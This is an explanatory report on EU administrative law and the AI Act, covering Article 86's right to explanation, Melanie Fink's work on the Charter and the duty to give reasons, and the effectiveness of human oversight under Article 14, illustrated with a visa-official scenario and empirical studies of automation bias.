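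These cases concern private companies, but an earlier SCHUFA judgment could help people who challenge public authorities. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly on" it. If the same applies to a risk score that an official routinely follows, the official's signature would not take the case outside the rules on automated decisions. That would considerably narrow the gap in data protection law, though it would still be necessary to prove how much weight the official gave the score.

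Article 86 of the AI Act is largely untested. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria asked the Court of Justice about it in a dispute over automatically generated phone bills. Its 17 questions included whether a judge can demand a trader's source code, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). In December 2025, the Court of Justice rejected a second reference involving the same parties because the Bulgarian court had not adequately explained why it needed an answer, according to the Official Journal's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). A further case from Sofia, about an expert report prepared with software, was still pending in August 2026. It raises the questions of how much explanation Article 86 requires and whether courts can ask about provisions that do not yet apply, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25,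 DZI* explains.

A line of cases that does not involve AI may be a better guide to what the Court will expect of public authorities. In Hungary, the security agencies' opinions bind the immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the person concerned learns the reasons. Domestic courts can read the classified file, but Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, objects that this does not help people answer the allegations against them. She describes the Court's latest judgment as reinforcing the right to know. Matevžič is a legal officer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has litigated on the issue for years. An authority that follows an opaque risk score is in much the same position as the Hungarian one, except that there may be no file for a judge to read.

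### How the AI Act could bring the Charter into national offices

National authorities make most decisions that affect people's daily lives, often in fields such as welfare where national law dominates. In *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act*, Fink (2025) argued that the Act may nonetheless subject some of these decisions to the Charter and the general principles of EU law.

The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice requires a "direct relationship" between EU law and what the authority is doing, so the mere existence of an EU law on the subject is not enough. The Court looks above all for a specific EU rule that governs the activity and is separate from the fundamental right itself. One procedure can therefore fall partly under the Charter and partly outside it.

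Fink expects the AI Act to bring procedural questions within the scope of the Charter more readily than substantive ones. The Act sets rules for how authorities assess, supervise and explain their use of AI, but not for who should receive a benefit. It also regulates AI systems more than the decisions people make with them, so the Charter is most likely to apply to the steps that involve the AI system most directly.

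Her example is an authority that uses AI to estimate how likely students are to commit loan fraud. The authority uses the resulting profiles to decide whose homes to inspect, and may then demand repayment.

| What the authority does | Rule in the AI Act | Does the Charter apply? | How sure Fink is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates risk profiles with AI | Prior fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) and human oversight (Article 26) | Yes, also to national rules that give effect to these safeguards | "Clearly" |
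| Explains a decision based on a profile | Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Yes, so the authority must give proper reasons, hear the student and offer an effective remedy | "We may thus speculate" |
| Decides whether an inspection or repayment demand is justified | None on the substance | No, unless other EU law applies | "Probably" |

The speculative step would help the student most in practice, but it has some weak points. Article 86 covers only decisions that are based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. The decision to inspect a home follows directly from the profile, but the authority could argue that an inspection alone does not change the student's legal position. The repayment demand clearly has legal effects, but the authority could say that it is based on what the inspectors found. Fink wrote only that the profile had "possibly" influenced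 the decision to revoke the loan. If a court accepted both arguments, the student would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 at either stage.

Another difficulty is that Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the right to an explanation. If Article 86 triggers the EU duty to give reasons, and that duty provides the same right, Article 86 would seem to rule out its own application. A court could avoid this circularity by counting only rights that apply independently of Article 86, such as those in data protection law, but no EU court has yet had to explain how Article 86 and the duty to give reasons fit together.

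Other administrative lawyers also give grounds for caution, though not in reply to Fink's article. Demková's criticism implies that invoking the Charter achieves little if an authority cannot find out how its own system works. But her solution supports the direction of Fink's argument. She reads Article 86 together with the duty to give reasons, and concludes that authorities should have to consult the provider before they explain a decision. Oriol Mir, on whom Fink relies for the point that duties vary with the authority's role and the system's risk class, put the phrase "much ado about nothing" in the title of his article on the Act. The risk classes limit Fink's argument, because an authority whose system is not listed in Annex III owes no explanation under Article 86.

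Even if Fink is right, the student gains better reasons and a way to contest them, but national rather than EU law would probably still determine whether the profiles led to discrimination or the inspections violated privacy. Fink found the practical effect hard to predict because it depends on how much national law already requires. She was more confident that, wherever the Charter applies, the Court of Justice gains the power to review what national authorities do, which moves part of administrative law from the national to the European level.

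### Reasons and human dignity

In 2024 the Dutch Research Council awarded Fink a Veni grant for a three-year project (2025–2028), "Gateways for Humanity: The Duty to Reason in the Automated State". According to Leiden University's *Veni grant for Melanie Fink* (2024), the project aims to use the duty to give reasons to increase human involvement in automated procedures.

In her earlier work, Fink valued reasons mainly because they help people challenge decisions. In Leiden University's *Creating space for dignity and empathy* (2024), she said this view was too narrow. Reasons can also help a person feel "seen or heard as a human being", and she called it dehumanising to reduce a life to a series of data, as Dutch authorities did when they profiled recipients of childcare benefits. She wants civil servants to act as gatekeepers between people and machines.

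Leiden University's *Do we need a right to a human explanation?* (2025) outlines a talk in which Fink considered whether an "explainer algorithm" could explain decisions instead of a person. The answer depends on what the explanation is for. An algorithm might be enough if people only need to be able to challenge a decision, but "robot explanations" will not help if the problem is a lack of empathy and dignity. In May 2025, according to Leiden University, she proposed that the people who oversee AI systems could also serve as "human explainers".

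The two purposes can conflict. The official who is best at making an applicant feel heard may not know how the system reached its result, like the officer in Demková's ETIAS example. A kind but inaccurate explanation would be useless for a legal challenge and would probably not respect the applicant's dignity either. Human explainers would therefore need information about the system and time to talk to people, which would reduce the savings that make automation attractive to governments.

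In June 2025, Fink presented these ideas to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman had opened an initiative on the Commission's use of AI in decision-making in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* (2025). Leiden University's profile of Fink does not yet attribute any publication to the grant.

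## Human oversight under the AI Act, 2025–2026

Fink was an assistant professor when her edited volume on EU remedies came out in 2024. By March 2026, Leiden University listed her as an associate professor, and she had begun to study the people who supervise AI systems. She had touched on the subject in August 2022, in a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* article with Michèle Finck about the Court of Justice's strict standards for authorities that use AI. The headline was "Ohne menschliche Kontrolle geht es nicht" (roughly, "It won't work without human control"). Her later work is more doubtful about how much human control achieves.

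Fink's analysis of Article 14, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, circulated as a preprint in 2025. Hart published her chapter on the article in May 2026, in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act: A Thematic Commentary*, and Fink discussed the research on the podcast *The Binary Agora*. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises both.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers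 must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models penalties for failed oversight, the article requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present.

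A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer cannot act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But this requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Public authorities are most likely to want such systems in those fields, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

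The deployer has a matching duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility badly, because the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and is partly caused by conditions there. They also doubt that anyone can enforce the awareness requirement, because proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often impossible.

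The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due to take effect in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

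### Authority, comprehension and environment

The Act does not define "effective" oversight. Fink organises its requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and the environment in which they work. The first two correspond closely to Article 14(4), which covers the power to override the system and the ability to understand it and interpret its output. The third has less basis in the text. Article 14 mentions interface tools and the context of use, and the "support" in Article 26(2) could include enough time and a manageable workload, but neither article specifies how much time an overseer needs or what workload is manageable.

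Sterz and colleagues had proposed a similar test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They argue that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and "fitting intentions" for the role. Causal power corresponds to Fink's marker of authority, and access to information to her marker of comprehension. Intentions have no obvious place among her markers, unless her marker of environment includes what an employer rewards.

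Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with what welfare recipients had reported and sent them debt notices when the figures differed. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, staff could in theory override the system and understood it well enough to do so. Many still processed the notices without proper review because internal targets favoured volume over accuracy.

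### Three roles for the human in the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for a person's involvement in automated decisions, but it covers roles with very different requirements. Fink pointed out on the podcast that it can mean an engineer who helps train the system, a civil servant who reviews each output, or someone who can stop it.

She therefore distinguishes roles by their purpose. Output-oriented roles are meant to improve the result, process-oriented roles to make the procedure fair to those it affects, and accountability-oriented roles to have someone answer for the decision. Fink thinks oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match tasks that people can do well. In her view, people can't check the accuracy of an algorithm's output well, but they can provide what she calls the "ear" by listening to the person affected, who is entitled to a hearing. This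 fits her earlier proposal that overseers also act as "human explainers".

*Human oversight of AI*, published in In-Mind, illustrates the problem with accuracy using a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overrode the system at every disagreement would get ten more patients in every 100 wrong than the system alone. The doctor's review helps only if the doctor can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes, and being a good doctor does not guarantee that.

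The weaker a system is, the more likely a reviewer is to improve on its decisions. Fink's claim is therefore most convincing for systems that outperform their overseers on average, and less so for a crude risk score that an experienced official could beat.

### An illustration: the visa official

In a hypothetical case, a visa official has to decide 60 applications in a seven-hour day, which leaves seven minutes for each. A program scores each applicant's risk of overstaying, and the official can accept or override the score. One applicant has a high score, but her papers look in order.

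Annex III covers programs that assess such risks, so Article 14 would apply. The two-person check would not apply, because the program does not identify anyone biometrically. If the provider has supplied an override button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and the visa office has sent the official on a training course, both have, on paper, done much of what the Act requires.

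The official's oversight looks weaker when assessed against Fink's markers. The official has the authority to override the score, but that authority is weaker if the manager requires a written justification for every override and none for accepting a score. The official may understand the system in general but be unable to tell whether this score is wrong. The environment is the worst problem, because seven minutes is not enough time to telephone the applicant's employer or ask her about a gap in her bank statements.

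Something similar happened in Poland, where employment offices used a program between 2014 and 2019 that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

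The official's chances of success also depend on the role. The official will struggle to check the output, partly because nobody finds out whether an applicant who was refused a visa would have overstayed, so there is little feedback on which high scores were wrong. Hearing the applicant is more realistic, provided the office allows time for it. The official is also accountable for the refusal, having signed it, even if the score largely determined the outcome.

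Fink describes this combination of formal responsibility and little real influence as setting the human up for failure. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), she warns in her preprint that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent.

The applicant's position is somewhat better. Under the rule in Fink's book, liability follows legal power. The visa authority was legally free to ignore the score, so it could not simply blame the software. It might still argue that it was reasonable to rely on the program, a defence whose scope Fink left open in 2021. Neither rule would stop the authority from blaming the official internally.

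The visa office could relieve the official by no longer requiring a signature on every file. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people whose involvement each decision requires from overseers, who can intervene without taking part in every case. A person who rubber-stamps every output provides no meaningful oversight, while someone who monitors the system with a real capacity to intervene may provide more. The office could let most scores take effect and give a few trained people an hour for each suspicious case. That might catch more errors, but most applicants would lose the "ear" that Fink says a human can provide. The decisions on their applications would also become fully automated and therefore subject to data protection law's restrictions.

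### What experiments have found

The largest recent study comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and credit lending, and added interviews and workshops. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

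This supports Fink's caution. If overseers accept unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones, they do little to prevent discrimination. The result also suggests that authority and comprehension are not enough when the organisation's goals conflict with fairness. But the experiment studied hiring and lending, and civil servants have legal duties of impartiality that might make them behave differently. It was also about fairness, and overseers might do better with plain factual errors.

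The EDPS cites older medical studies that are discouraging on that point. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressant treatments, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The second result is a problem for efforts to improve oversight by making AI easier to understand, because an explanation can make overseers more confident without helping them spot the mistake.

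According to In-Mind's article, there is limited evidence that oversight reduces the risks of AI, and human involvement may simply make people feel better about the technology. These experiments also provide no support for the more hopeful half of Fink's argument. They measured whether people correct a system's output, not whether a hearing with an official leads to fairer treatment or makes those affected feel respected.

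### The case for requiring oversight, and Fink's reply

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons to require human oversight, and they roughly match Fink's three roles. People may catch errors and bias. They can answer for a decision, whereas an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable. They can also show empathy, like a teacher who discovers that a student is failing because they look after younger siblings.

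Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge the objections to human oversight. They give the example of police officers who check AI analyses of airline passenger records before anyone investigates a traveller. These officers may trust the system too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. Corrêa and colleagues still consider the extra check preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. They criticise the Act for supporting the aims of oversight only partly. For example, it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

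*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether the legal requirement is met. An auditor can work through a checklist, checking whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a system can pass without anyone overseeing it effectively. Researchers can also observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. This provides evidence of how effective the oversight is, but it is expensive and the results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear.

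The visa office would probably pass the checklist. In an experiment, testers could add a few deliberately wrong scores to the day's 60 files and count how many the official corrects. This would partly avoid the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier raise, since the testers would know which scores were wrong. It would be less useful for discrimination, because people disagree about which results are fair.

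Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. The European standard on human oversight was still in development in December 2025, when Spain's AI regulator published its guide to the subject (AESIA, 2025).

Fink also sees value in human involvement, but she worries that organisations will treat it as a reason to relax other safeguards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* credits her with identifying an inverse relationship between the intensity of oversight and those safeguards. IBM's Watson for Oncology, another of the EDPS's examples, shows how this can happen. It recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it.

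On the podcast, Fink said that avoiding "a complete disaster" should never depend on the human alone. Article 14(2) supports her view by directing oversight in particular at risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", which include good data, risk management and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot excuse an inaccurate system on the grounds that an official reviews its scores.
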